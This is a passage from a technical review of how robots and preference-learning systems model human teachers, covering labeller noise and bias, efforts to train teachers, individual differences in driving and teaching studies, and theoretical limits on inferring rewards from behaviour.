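### How the robot changes its teacher

Hedlund and colleagues (2021) asked participants to teach a robot three tasks, but had programmed it to succeed or fail regardless of what they taught it. When the robot failed, participants trusted both the robot and themselves less, and found the task harder. These are measures of attitude and workload, so they don't establish that discouraged teachers go on to give worse demonstrations.

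People may also change their answers because they know a machine will learn from them. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments by Treiman and colleagues in which people sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach a learning system a norm. This breaks the assumption that a choice reveals what the person would want for themselves, even though it isn't a lapse in reasoning.

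Tests on recorded data can't detect either effect. Recorded demonstrations don't change however badly the robot is doing, so an algorithm that would frustrate a real teacher can still score well.

### Simulating an unreliable labeller

Most tests of preference learning don't use people. Training a robot can take thousands of comparisons, and researchers repeat the training many times to compare algorithms. Lee, Smith and colleagues therefore built *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark of simulated labellers with deliberate flaws. A review, *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), calls it the first benchmark to evaluate these algorithms consistently without expensive human feedback.

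The starting point is a perfect labeller, who always prefers the clip with more total reward. Each of the others changes one thing:

- The noisy labeller follows the Boltzmann model with β = 1.
- The mistaken labeller gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, however obvious the right one is.
- The short-sighted labeller discounts earlier moments by 10% per step, so the last ten steps of a 50-step clip carry 65% of the weight.
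- One undecided labeller calls two clips equal if their rewards are close, and another skips the question if neither clip shows much of the desired behaviour.

Lee and colleagues tested two learning algorithms on two simulated walking robots and two simulated robot-arm tasks, with ten runs each. Both algorithms learned fairly well from the perfect and undecided labellers, but often performed poorly with the noisy and mistaken ones. Lee and colleagues describe this as a general pattern, give no single figure for how much each flaw hurt performance, and draw no separate conclusion about short-sightedness. On the difficult task of teaching a four-legged robot to walk, the undecided labellers were more useful than the perfect one. One plausible reason is that a tie also carries information, whereas forcing a labeller to choose can make a trivial difference look important.

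The noisy and mistaken labellers probably cause trouble for different reasons. The noisy labeller follows the Boltzmann formula, which both algorithms assume, so the likely problem is that there are too few labels to average out the noise. The mistaken labeller errs 10% of the time, even on comparisons where the formula predicts far fewer errors. With β = 1 and clips that differ by five points, for example, the predicted rate is 0.7%. A learner can then distort its reward function to explain accidental errors.

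None of these labellers improves with practice, gets tired or loses confidence. The thresholds of the undecided labellers rise as the robot improves, but Lee and colleagues introduced that rule to handle tasks whose rewards are on different scales. The benchmark therefore covers random scatter and one fixed bias, but leaves out most of the ways a real teacher changes. *RIME* (2024), a method for learning from noisy preferences, still used the benchmark's labellers three years later.

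### Can training make people more consistent?

Engineers could train teachers to behave more like the simple model instead of building a more complicated one. Some evidence suggests this works. Cakmak and Takayama (2014) asked novices to teach a robot to fold a towel. Everyone received a manual, and some also received either a written tutorial or a video of another person teaching. The video helped most, partly because few people read the whole manual. Sakr and colleagues found that people taught better after watching an expert, after practising by trial and error, or after holding the robot's gripper while it replayed an expert's movement. Watching an expert reduced teaching time the most. But Orendt and colleagues found no difference in teaching success between people given brief spoken instructions and people given a graphical tutorial.

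Teaching people how to divide up a task is harder. Someone who wants a robot to set a table for any number of guests should teach reusable parts, such as placing a fork, that the robot can combine as needed, instead of demonstrating the whole job for two guests and again for three. *Negative Result for Learning from Demonstration* (Gopalan et al., 2022) reported that most people didn't teach this way unprompted. Of the kinds of training it compared, only a video of an expert teaching in the same setting worked. Training won't scale if every new kitchen or workshop needs its own expert video.

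*Investigating the Impact of Experience on a User's Ability to Perform Hierarchical Abstraction* (2023), a follow-up by Moorman, Gopalan and colleagues, had more encouraging results. The researchers gave 28 people a practice task and then four settings in varying order: packing boxes, setting a table, mixing soil and dispensing medicine. In each setting, participants first taught the robot without help, then watched a video of an expert teaching there. Over about three hours, they divided new tasks into more useful parts, taught faster and recorded fewer redundant parts. The order of the settings can't explain this, because the researchers balanced it across participants. But everybody got both practice and videos, so the experiment can't show which helped. Participants also never saw what the robot would have done with their demonstrations.

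Moorman, Luebbers and colleagues added that missing feedback in *Teaching the Teacher*, presented at the HRI conference in 2026. Their system gives three kinds of guidance while people teach. A large AI model comments on whether the proposed parts of a task will transfer to other tasks, the real robot performs what it has learned, and an augmented-reality display shows a virtual robot doing so. They also measured the gap between how well people thought the robot performed and how well it did, which matters because a teacher who misjudges the robot will correct the wrong things. (Reciprocal MIND MELD, a driving system, also gives people feedback on their demonstrations.)

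*Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment* (Moorman, Schalkwyk and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned test of both approaches outside the laboratory, which has no results yet. People who care for older adults will teach a pair of robot arms in a realistic home. One group will receive training on a first visit and live feedback on two more, while the other will make only the two feedback visits. The trained group will therefore also have had more practice, which the planned analysis tries to adjust for.

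### Teaching people to fit the formula

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues go further, and try to make people's comparisons follow whichever formula the learning algorithm assumes. They study two main versions of the Boltzmann model, which differ in what goes into the exponent. The standard version uses the partial return, the total reward collected during a clip. The alternative uses regret, the amount of reward that poor decisions threw away:

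regret = Σₜ [ V*(sₜ) − Q*(sₜ, aₜ) ]

Here V*(s) is the most reward anyone could expect to collect from state s onwards, and Q*(s, a) is the most they could expect if they take action a first. Suppose the coffee robot loses one point per step and gets a large reward at the desk. One clip shows it taking three steps towards the desk, and another shows it taking three steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −3, so the standard model predicts an even split for any β. But walking away has a regret of 6, because the robot wasted three steps and needs three more to return, while walking towards the desk has a regret of 0. With β = 1, the regret model predicts that 99.8% of people will prefer the clip of the robot approaching the desk.

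The experiments used a simple game in which a vehicle makes deliveries on a grid. To check whether people's comparisons followed a given formula, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught participants the reward for each event. They tried to influence the comparisons by displaying each clip's partial return or regret, training people to calculate it, or rewording the question. To encourage people to use partial return, for instance, they replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?"

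In another version of the game, which included chance events, the researchers also tested a third formula, the change in expected return. This formula counts good and bad luck as well as good and bad decisions. In a game without chance, it is equivalent to regret.

| Method | Formula | People (influenced / control) | Did comparisons fit it better? | Did the learned reward improve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
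| Display the score | Partial return | 39 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Display the score | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Train, then test in the same game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes | No, it got worse |
| Train, then test in the same game | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Train, then test in a new game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Train, then test in a new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | No | Yes |
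| Reword the question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | Yes | Yes |
| Reword the question | Regret | 9 / 9 | Not significantly | Yes |
| Reword it in a game with chance events | Change in expected return | 10 / 10 | Not significantly | Yes |
| Reword it in a game with chance events | Regret | 10 / 10 | Not significantly | Mixed |

Displaying the score worked reliably, but it is impractical because an engineer who could calculate the score would already know the reward. Training is practical, but its effect carried over to a new game only for partial return, which is easier to calculate than regret. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret exhausted people, who also reported more trouble concentrating. Training meant to make people more consistent may therefore tire them and make them inconsistent in a new way.

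Comparisons that fitted the preference model better also didn't always produce a better learned reward. In one experiment the comparisons fitted partial return more closely but the learned reward got worse, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of recovering a reward from partial returns. In another, the comparisons didn't move towards regret but the learned reward improved anyway. The practical experiments had only nine or ten people per group, and the significance tests treated each person's answers as separate observations, so the results are less certain than the p-values suggest.

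A simpler option is to leave people untrained and change the formula from partial return to regret. In the new game, untrained people's comparisons fitted regret better than trained people's comparisons fitted partial return. The case for training is stronger when regret, the more realistic formula, takes too much computation.

### Letting reliability vary

A model can also allow for a person who is reliable in some situations and not in others. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, replaces the constant β with a function β(s) of the state. Written with rewards instead of Lerner's costs, the probability of a path becomes

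P(ξ | θ, β) = exp( Σₛ β(s) · R(s; θ) ) / Z

where the sum runs over the states along the path, and Z adds up the same exponential for every possible path. Someone might steer carefully near the laptop, where β is high, and carelessly in open space, where it is low.

Letting β vary by place allows the model to represent systematic error, which a constant β can't, as well as changing the amount of random error. Suppose one path costs two points in a place where β = 1, and another costs one point in a place where β = 5. The second path is better, but the exponents are −2 and −5, so the model predicts that the person will take the worse path 95% of the time. This error is odd, though, because the modelled person exaggerates costs in the places where they are supposed to be most reliable.

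As with a constant β, carefulness is hard to distinguish from strong preference, and here the problem arises separately in every state. Lerner proposes observing several people who share a goal but are reliable in different states. In a small grid world, the method recovered the parameters of simulated agents built to follow the model. Lerner planned experiments with human data but didn't complete them, so there is no evidence yet that people behave as the model describes.

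LOPAL, a system by Heidersberger and colleagues, handles variation within a single demonstration and has been tested with real people. It records the arm's position and the quality of the movement at each moment. To produce a new movement, it looks up the positions that went with high quality at each stage of the task. If one demonstration starts well and ends badly, and another does the reverse, the robot can combine the two good halves. Where every demonstration was poor, the robot connects the good stretches on either side with a straight line, slows down, and turns on a red light to prompt the person for a correction.

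Eight people used LOPAL to teach a robot arm to trace a copper pipe with a probe without losing contact. LOPAL's learning method outperformed a similar method that ignored demonstration quality on all six sets of demonstrations tested, by up to 27.31% depending on the number of demonstrations. Participants also found teaching with LOPAL less physically demanding than guiding the arm through the whole task. Much of the performance improvement may come from simply deleting the bad moments in demonstrations. In a driving simulation, doing that and learning from the rest also led to far fewer errors than ignoring quality.

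LOPAL needs a measure of quality at every moment. This was easy for the pipe, because the robot could detect when the probe lost contact. A robot carrying coffee could also measure spills, but it has no sensor for how much someone minds the cup passing over their laptop.

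## How much do people differ from one another?

People can differ in skill, in strategy and in what they want, and a recording of their behaviour isn't enough to distinguish these differences. Someone who steers the coffee robot over the laptop may be unable to manage the longer path, may have a habit of lifting the cup high and crossing quickly, or may care more about hot coffee than about an old laptop.

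To isolate differences in skill, an experimenter needs a score that everyone is trying to raise. To isolate differences in strategy, the experimenter needs people who have the same goal and reach it about equally well. To isolate differences in what people want, the experimenter has to let them choose between results they don't have to produce themselves, as a passenger does when choosing between two drivers.

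Skill is the easiest difference to measure. The students who taught Pepper to clean shared a goal and were scored from photographs. Robomimic, a widely used collection of recorded demonstrations, groups some of its operators by proficiency. Differences in strategy and in what people want are harder to establish, and the best-known evidence for them is weaker than its reputation suggests.

### Three people and one flight plan

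The classic example of differing strategies comes from a flight simulator. In *Learning to Fly*, Sammut, Hurst and colleagues (1992) recorded people flying a simulated aircraft and trained autopilots to copy them. *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (Bain and Sammut, 2001) describes the experiment in detail. Three people each flew the same plan 30 times, taking off, climbing to 2,000 feet, levelling out, making two turns, lining up with the runway, descending and landing. They steered with a mouse and set thrust and flaps from the keyboard. Each flight produced up to 1,000 control actions, or about 90,000 in total.

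A learning program then turned these records into decision trees, which are nested if-then rules. The flight had seven stages, and each needed four trees, one each for the elevator, rollers, thrust and flaps. Sammut and colleagues built a separate autopilot for each person.

Bain and Sammut explain that they kept each pilot's data separate because people can fly the same plan in different ways. An aircraft gains lift as it speeds up, so one pilot can hold a steady altitude by adjusting the throttle, while another can regularly adjust the elevators, which tip the nose up or down. Mixing the two methods could be worse than using either one, because a separate tree operates each control. An autopilot trained on both pilots might respond to a climb by making both corrections at once, or neither.

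A single pilot's slips caused much less trouble than differences between pilots. The flight logs contained many stray actions and corrections after lapses of attention, but the program pruned branches that rested on too few examples, and the resulting autopilot flew very smoothly. Pruning works on slips because they follow no pattern, but it wouldn't remove a second pilot's method, which is just as regular as the first's.

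This is a good argument for separate policies, but the experiment didn't test it. Bain and Sammut say that using one person's data at a time simplified the learning task. They describe no autopilot trained on all three people, so the study can't show how much worse one would have flown. Gombolay cites the study as evidence about experts and calls the participants "commercial aviation pilots", but Bain and Sammut's description of the experiment doesn't mention that any of them flew professionally. The participants' different methods may also partly reflect differences in skill, because Bain and Sammut describe the throttle as the preferred way to hold altitude. Three people are also too few to show how common each method is.

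### Do people want a car that drives as they do?

Cars provide better evidence about wants, because a passenger can judge a ride without driving. Much research on personalised self-driving cars assumes that people want the car to copy their own driving. *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) tested this assumption with 15 students in a simulator.

The students first drove a 9.6-mile track. At a later session they rode as passengers through parts of the same route in four simulated cars: one that replayed their own driving, one that replayed another student's, an aggressive one and a defensive one. The students didn't know that one of the cars drove in their own style. To keep them from recognizing it, Basu and colleagues changed the scenery, reordered the tasks and smoothed out wobbles in the steering. They gave each style a defensiveness score,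 based on measures such as the distance to the car in front and the speed on turns.

On average, the students preferred a more defensive driving style than their own (p = 0.012). Nine of the 15 preferred a style other than their own in at least one of the four driving tests. The other six gave their own style the top rating in all four tests, alone or tied with another, without knowing whose it was.

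The gap also depended on the situation, and was significant in only two of the four tests, a lane change with another car approaching fast and a left turn at a traffic light. In another lane-changing test, the average choice was more aggressive than the students' own driving. Several students had left more room than any of the other cars did, so they could choose only their own style or a more aggressive one. The overall p-value is probably too low, because the analysis treated each student's choices in the four tests as independent.

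In each test, between 80% and 93% of students preferred the car they thought drove most like them, but between 46% and 67% failed to identify their own driving. In defensiveness, the style students thought was theirs had a correlation of 0.86 with the style they preferred, but only 0.40 with their real style. Basu and colleagues conclude that people want a car to drive the way they think they drive. The influence could also run the other way, if people who consider themselves good drivers enjoy a ride and then assume it resembles their own driving.

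A car that learns only from its owner's driving may learn the wrong reward, because the same person has one θ in the likelihood when driving and another when riding as a passenger. If everyone wanted the same change, an engineer could easily fix this by copying the owner's driving and adding a fixed amount of caution.

But people don't all want the same change. In *MAVERIC*, Schrum, Sumner and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network on the driving of 30 people and then used it with 24 new ones. The network summarised each person's style in three numbers and used them to predict the person's speed, following distance and lane changes. The researchers could then make the simulated car drive more aggressively or more cautiously than the person did, by the equivalent of 15 points on an aggressive-driving questionnaire scored from 11 to 55.

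The drivers' average speeds ranged from about 55 mph, the speed limit, at the cautious end of the scale to 79 mph at the aggressive end. More than 20% preferred the more aggressive car to the one that copied them, and more than 25% preferred the more cautious one. Making every car more cautious than its owner by the same amount would therefore annoy some owners.

Schrum and colleagues looked for traits that might predict what each person wanted. More conscientious people tended to rate the cautious car as more competent than the copy (a correlation of magnitude 0.71), while people who described themselves as fast drivers tended to rate the aggressive car as more competent and trustworthy. Some of these results could be due to chance, because testing five personality traits against four ratings and two pairs of cars gives 40 correlations, and about two of those would be significant by chance.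 Conscientiousness was related to all four ratings in both comparisons, which is harder to attribute to chance, although the ratings probably overlap. Schrum and colleagues call the analysis exploratory and don't claim that personality causes the preference.

Newer studies also find that people lean towards caution on average. In a German simulator study, *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), participants preferred a more passive style on rural roads, and the results didn't support the hypothesis that people want a car to mimic them. In *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Shah, Weber and Luedtke, 2026), 14 people used an on-screen menu to adjust an automated car on a simulated motorway. The adjusted car drove more slowly and smoothly than they did, left larger gaps and kept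 closer to the middle of the lane.

Some of these differences may come from the software. The menu let participants set acceleration, overtaking and following distance but not position within the lane, so the more central position may not reflect what anyone wanted. Shah and colleagues also report that people's automated preferences were often "inversely related" to their own driving, because a measure of similarity was negative for most participants. This measure can be negative even when faster drivers choose faster settings. Suppose three people drive at 120, 125 and 130 km/h and set the car to 100, 105 and 110 respectively. The average of all six speeds is 115, which is below all the drivers' own speeds but above all their chosen settings. If Shah and colleagues standardised the two sets of data together, a shared preference for a more cautious car would therefore look like an inverse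 relation.

People also differ in how much they want to hand over to a car. *Towards Informed Autonomy Design* (2026) reports a survey of 126 drivers, who rated how much autonomy an in-car assistant should have for each of 14 functions. The average rating ran from 0.53 for starting a film to 2.77 for giving a weather update. For any one function, the standard deviation between people was 0.92 to 1.43, while the standard deviation between the functions' averages was about 0.55. Ratings of a single function therefore varied between people roughly twice as much as average ratings varied between functions. Some of the variation between people may be noise, because they answered a questionnaire without experiencing the autonomy levels they chose.

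Driving habits appear to be a poor predictor of this preference. *I don't like things where I do not have control* (2025) presents a preliminary analysis of answers from 206 people. Their reported errors and risk-taking at the wheel had a correlation of −0.01 with the level of autonomy they would accept in a self-driving car, and of 0.12 with their trust in it. Neither correlation was significant, but one of 0.14 would have been in a sample of this size, so any relation is probably weak.

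### Forty people teach a robot about household objects

In a home, a robot also has to cope with differences in what people call things. *How Do Human Users Teach a Continual Learning Robot in Repeated Interactions?* (Ayub, Mehta and colleagues, 2023) measured these differences with 40 students, who each taught a Fetch robot over five sessions. In each session, a student showed the robot five objects, entered a name for each on a tablet and saved pictures of it. The student then asked for objects by name, and the robot tried to find and point to them.

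Students agreed on names for some objects much more than for others. For both the apple and the banana, 90% of students used the most common name. But a red cup received 14 different names, and only 25% of students used the most popular one, "Red Cup". One student named the stapler "The Better Robot". Ten students used one name for at least two objects, such as "Cup" for a green cup, a red cup and a mug. Seven gave more than one name to the same object.

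The students also taught in different ways. Half started more than one round of teaching in at least one session, although the demonstration had shown them only one. Eighteen of the 40 retaught an object within the same session after the robot got it wrong. All the students had the same task, so these are mainly differences in strategy.

Ayub and colleagues compared two learning methods, with 20 students assigned to each. One method retrained a neural network only on the current session's pictures, so the robot forgot earlier objects, and its accuracy fell from 52% in the first session to 26% in the fifth. The other stored a summary of every object the robot had seen, and accuracy stayed level, at 53% in the first session and 55% in the fifth.

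Sixteen of the 40 students had some experience programming robots, and Ayub and colleagues call them experts. The experts showed the robot about six pictures of each object, while the others showed about four. The difference grew over the sessions with the forgetful robot, and by the last one the experts were showing 11.5 pictures and the others 3.1. Yet the robots taught by experts were not significantly more accurate (p = 0.49).

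Differences between people matter for robot learning only if the learning method is sensitive to them. Experts and non-experts differed more than threefold in how many pictures they showed the forgetful robot, with no detectable effect on accuracy, while the choice of learning method changed accuracy by a factor of two. The extra pictures probably didn't help because the robot's network trained only on the current session's objects, so more pictures of those couldn't restore the objects it had forgotten. Only six students ever retaught objects from earlier sessions.

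The strange names were probably harmless for a similar reason. Each robot had one teacher, who later asked for objects in their own words, so "The Better Robot" works as a name for a stapler if the teacher remembers it. It would cause confusion only if the robot had to serve somebody else or learn from several people at once. Calling three objects "Cup" is a problem even with one teacher, because a request for "Cup" could mean any of them.

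Ayub and colleagues found no significant difference between experts and non-experts, but their study could have missed a small one. With 16 experts, 24 non-experts and the spread they report, a difference in any single session would have to reach about 10 percentage points to be significant. Averaging over five sessions would reveal smaller differences, though not necessarily all of them. Programming experience is also a poor measure of teaching skill, and Ayub and colleagues suggest that even the experts may not have understood how this kind of robot learns.

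Ayub and colleagues think that naming habits affected the robot, because its accuracy varied so much between students. In another version of the paper, they state this more firmly, calling the effect significant. But chance could produce much of that variation. If a robot has a 53% chance of finding each object and a student tests five, luck alone gives a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points. The observed standard deviation in the first session was 19 points. The two versions also differ on whether students taught the forgetful robot differently from the other one, so the finding that experts worked harder with it is not fully settled.

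### Differences within and between countries

All these samples are small and local, and people might differ far more across the world. *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018) presents the Global Preferences Survey, a survey of about 80,000 people in 76 countries on their willingness to take risks, their patience, their trust in others and several other attitudes. The survey did not involve robots, but two of these attitudes have direct counterparts in a robot's model of a person. Willingness to take risks affects whether someone prefers a guaranteed 20 points to a gamble, and patience corresponds to the discount factor.

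Average answers differed between countries, but people in the same country differed much more from one another. Country accounted for only around a tenth of the variation between individuals in risk, patience and trust, so two people from the same country typically differ about 95% as much as two people drawn from the whole sample. Setting a robot to the national average would therefore remove little of the error that comes from treating everyone alike.

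Some of the variation within countries is noise from people misreading questions or answering carelessly, which makes country look less important than it is. But even if half of the variation within countries were noise, country would account for less than a fifth of the remaining variation. The trust question needs particular caution because it is about trust in other people, and someone may trust their neighbours without trusting a robot arm.

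Researchers still need to study people in more than one place. A small difference in averages can leave one country with many more people at an extreme, and the survey measured general attitudes, not habits such as where people keep cups or how close they let a machine come.

### Who takes part in robot studies?

Schrum and colleagues note that studies of people and robots typically recruit college students. The studies in this section mostly fit that description or come close.

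| Study | People | Who they were | Kind of difference it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sammut and colleagues | 3 | Users of a flight simulator | Strategy, possibly mixed with skill |
| Basu and colleagues | 15 | Students, 12 of them aged 18–24 | Wants |
| Schrum and colleagues (test group) | 24 | Half recruited internally, half from the public; average ages 34 and 44 | Wants |
| Shah and colleagues | 14 | Volunteers in Oldenburg, Germany | Wants, mixed with the effects of the software |
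| *Towards Informed Autonomy Design* | 126 | Drivers aged 18–66, average age 31 | Stated wants |
| Ayub and colleagues | 40 | Students aged 18–37, mostly in engineering and computer science | Strategy in teaching |

Many of the people assistive robots are meant to help are very different from students. Gombolay's example is adults with mild cognitive impairment, who often need nursing care and live with someone who manages their daily activities. A sample of students probably understates the differences in skill among home robot users. The students who improved at teaching Pepper did so partly by using both hands, which someone with the use of only one arm can't do.

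Age may also affect what people want, though the evidence is mixed. Encyclopedia.pub summarises three studies in which people compared their own driving style with one or two others. In one, both younger and older participants preferred the style of a younger driver. In another, younger drivers preferred a defensive style and rejected their own. In the third, older drivers preferred their own style to a more aggressive one. Each study offered different alternatives, so the results don't directly contradict each other. Someone who rejects an aggressive style, for example, might still prefer one faster than their own.

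People also react differently when teaching goes wrong. According to Gombolay, some groups are more likely than others to blame themselves rather than the robot when it fails. Teachers may change a good demonstration if they blame themselves, or repeat a bad one if they blame the robot.

Studies with disabled people can reveal preferences that studies of students would miss. *Is More Autonomy Always Better?* (Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues, 2020) asked people with limited mobility about a robot that feeds its user. Participants did not prefer a partly autonomous robot to one that left more of the control to them. They preferred to direct it by voice when eating alone, but through a web page when eating with others, where spoken commands would interrupt the conversation. Ratings also differed between participants with more and less severe limitations, so it would be wrong to treat disabled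 users as one group, even in a model built for them.

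## What does a wrong human model do to the learned reward?

A wrong model of people can fit everything they did and still give the robot a reward that fails in the next situation. Numbers from the cup-stacking experiment show how. Suppose one person builds the stable tower (a certain 20 points) in 75% of trials and the unstable one (105 points one time in five, or 21 on average) in the rest. An engineer assumes the Boltzmann model with β = 1 and explains the choices by adding a bonus b for safety to the reward:

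P(stable) = 1 / (1 + exp(21 − 20 − b))

This equals 0.75 when b = 1 + ln 3, about 2.1 points. The learned reward reproduces the person's choices exactly, so nothing in the data looks wrong.

If the unstable tower falls only 70% of the time, it is worth 31.5 points on average, while the stable tower is worth 22.1 with its bonus. The model then gives a 99.99% probability that the person will choose the unstable tower. But a risk-averse person may still refuse. If x points are worth √x to them, the stable tower is worth 4.5 and the unstable one 3.1 on average. The model also fails if the fall rate stays at 80% and every payoff is ten times larger, because the learned bonus stays the same while the person's caution grows with the stakes. The stable tower is then worth 202.1 points with its bonus and the unstable one 210 on average, so the model predicts that the person will choose the unstable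 tower, but a person with the square-root reward still prefers the stable one.

The bonus also depends on the engineer's choice of β. It equals 1 + ln 3 / β, which is 1.2 points at β = 5 and 12 points at β = 0.1. All of these rewards fit the 75% equally well, but at a fall rate of 70%, the learner with β = 0.1 narrowly predicts the stable tower, while the others predict the gamble.

### Behaviour alone cannot separate wants from mistakes

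A liking for safety is only one explanation of the 75%. The person may instead care less about each extra point, or may overestimate the chance of a fall. The robot should help build the stable tower for someone who likes safety, but it should tell the real odds to someone who has misjudged them. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) proved that behaviour alone can never distinguish between such explanations.

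They describe a person by a reward and a planner, which is whatever turns the reward into a policy, including every bias and limitation. The learner sees only the resulting policy. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that it already knows this policy perfectly, so more data can't help. If someone always carries the coffee round the laptop, at least three explanations fit:

- The reward is zero everywhere, and the planner produces this behaviour whatever the reward. The person acts from habit and wants nothing.
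- The reward is 1 for every action the person takes and 0 for every other action, and the planner picks the action with the most immediate reward. The person never makes a mistake.
- The reward is −1 for every action the person takes and 0 for every other action, and the planner picks the action with the least immediate reward. The person hates everything they do.

Every possible reward fits the behaviour if the planner is strange enough. The robot has no safe policy either, because whatever policy it follows, some reward that fits the behaviour would make it lose at least half the most that any policy could lose under any reward.

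When theories fit equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward, and they show that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help. If we have the shortest program for any explanation that fits, we can add a few lines that run its planner on its reward to obtain the policy, and a few more that turn that policy into any of the three explanations above. All three are therefore close to the shortest possible length. Putting a minus sign in front of both the true reward and the true planner also adds almost nothing to the program, and it describes somebody who wants the opposite but acts against that wish. So the robot can't use simplicity to work out whether the person wants the laptop dry or wet.

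Two parts of this argument are less secure than the rest. Whether an explanation takes only "a few extra lines" depends on the programming language, and somebody could design one in which the true explanation is a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore have to assume a reasonable language, but nobody has defined precisely what counts as reasonable. They also argue, but don't prove, that the true explanation is much longer than the absurd ones, mainly because a full account of human bias needs a lot of detail. For example, it would have to explain why an irrelevant number seems to shift what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

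People nevertheless judge one another's wants and mistakes every day, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what is worth wanting and what counts as rational, and that they didn't learn these assumptions from observation alone. A robot needs such assumptions too. The Boltzmann model includes one, that β is positive, which rules out a person who hates everything they do. The practical question is how wrong such an assumption can be before the learned reward becomes useless.

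### Learning the bias instead of assuming it

An engineer could assume less and learn the planner from data along with the reward. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried this with simulated demonstrators in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. To get round the impossibility result, they assumed that a demonstrator plans the same way across similar tasks. They also had to assume either that the engineer knows the reward in some of the tasks or that the demonstrator is close to optimal.

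The demonstrators moved through random 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. One planned optimally, and the other five each had a bias. The myopic one looked only a few steps ahead. Two overvalued immediate rewards, but one gave in to temptations on the way while the other took a detour to avoid them. Another was overconfident that its moves would work, and the last was underconfident. Each of the six also had a noisy version, which chose among actions by the Boltzmann rule.

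Both versions trained a neural network, built to imitate planning, on 8,000 demonstrations. The version with known rewards learned the planner from 7,000 of them and then inferred the rewards behind the other 1,000. The version that assumed near-optimality first learned to plan from simulated optimal behaviour, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the demonstrations. The table shows the share of the best possible reward that a robot would earn by planning optimally with the reward it had learned, averaged over demonstrators.

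| What the learner assumed | Without noise | With noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal demonstrator | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Boltzmann demonstrator | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Learned planner, some rewards known | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Learned planner, near-optimal start | 87% | 86% | 86% |

On average, both learned planners beat both fixed assumptions. But the network only approximates planning, and the approximation lost more reward than the flexibility gained. Shah and colleagues replaced the network with an exact planning calculation designed for an optimal demonstrator. With such a demonstrator, the learned reward earned 98%, compared with 87% for the planner learned from known rewards. The exact calculation also beat both learned planners on all five noiseless biased demonstrators, although it was the wrong model for each. It earned only 9% when the demonstrator planned optimally but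 acted noisily. In these grids, ignoring random noise could therefore do far more damage than ignoring a bias.

The near-optimal start was essential. Without it, the learned reward earned less than 3% of the maximum. Yet this version predicted 72% of the optimal demonstrator's moves in new grids, compared with 64% for the version with the near-optimal start. Both figures are low partly because several moves are often equally good. An engineer who tested only the system's predictions of behaviour would therefore have picked the useless reward, as the impossibility result would suggest.

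No real person took part, and 8,000 demonstrations is far more than a household robot is likely to get. Shah and colleagues also call it a very strong assumption that the same planner applies to all tasks, because people probably have different biases in different tasks.

### Which errors leave the reward intact?

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which errors the standard models can absorb. Let f be the behavioural model that the learner assumes, and g the way the person really behaves. Each is a function that turns a reward into a policy. If the person's true reward is R*, the learner observes g(R*) and settles on a reward R′ that explains it:

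f(R′) = g(R*)

The assumed human model f is robust to the true model g if the learned reward R′ is equivalent to the true reward R*, whatever R* is. The definition also requires that f differs from g, can explain any behaviour g produces, and recovers a reward equivalent to R* when f is the correct model. The analysis assumes unlimited data, so it covers only errors that more data can't fix.

"Equivalent" can mean that the two rewards have the same best policies, or, more strictly, that they rank all policies in the same order. Suppose the coffee drinker's true rewards are 2 for passing the laptop on the left, 1 for passing it on the right and 0 for going over it, and they choose these paths 50%, 20% and 30% of the time. A Boltzmann learner will correctly conclude that left is best. But if a chair blocks the left side, the robot will carry the cup over the laptop, because the learner has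 ranked the other two paths in the wrong order.

Skalse and Abate analysed three models. In the first, people always act optimally. The second is the Boltzmann model applied step by step, with Q*(s, a) in the exponent, where Q*(s, a) is the most reward the person can expect if they take action a in state s. In the third, the maximum causal entropy model, people maximise their reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably.

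| Assumed model | Errors that keep the best policies right | Errors that keep the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None, and the ranking is unrecoverable even without an error |
| Boltzmann | Any error that leaves the best actions the most likely in every state, and every action possible | A wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | A wrong weight on the bonus |

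The result for best policies means that people don't have to follow the Boltzmann model's exponential formula. Their mistakes can follow any pattern as long as the best action stays the most likely. The tower builders break this condition if average points are their true reward, because they usually choose the worse tower.

In this analysis, a wrong β is harmless only in the setting where the person was observed, because there it just stretches or shrinks the reward and leaves the ranking unchanged. Skalse and Abate note that none of the standard models of the person, even when correct, can guarantee a reward that carries over when the consequences of actions change. In the tower example, the learners with β = 0.1, 1 and 5 all rank the stable tower first at a fall rate of 80%, as the theorem predicts, but they disagree when the fall rate changes to 70%.

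No standard model is robust to a wrong discount factor or to a wrong description of how actions change the world. Skalse and Abate found the result about the discount factor surprising, because engineers often choose it somewhat arbitrarily. However, their 2023 analysis required an exact match between rewards, and they thought a nearly correct discount factor would presumably give a similar reward.

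### Why nearly right may not be enough

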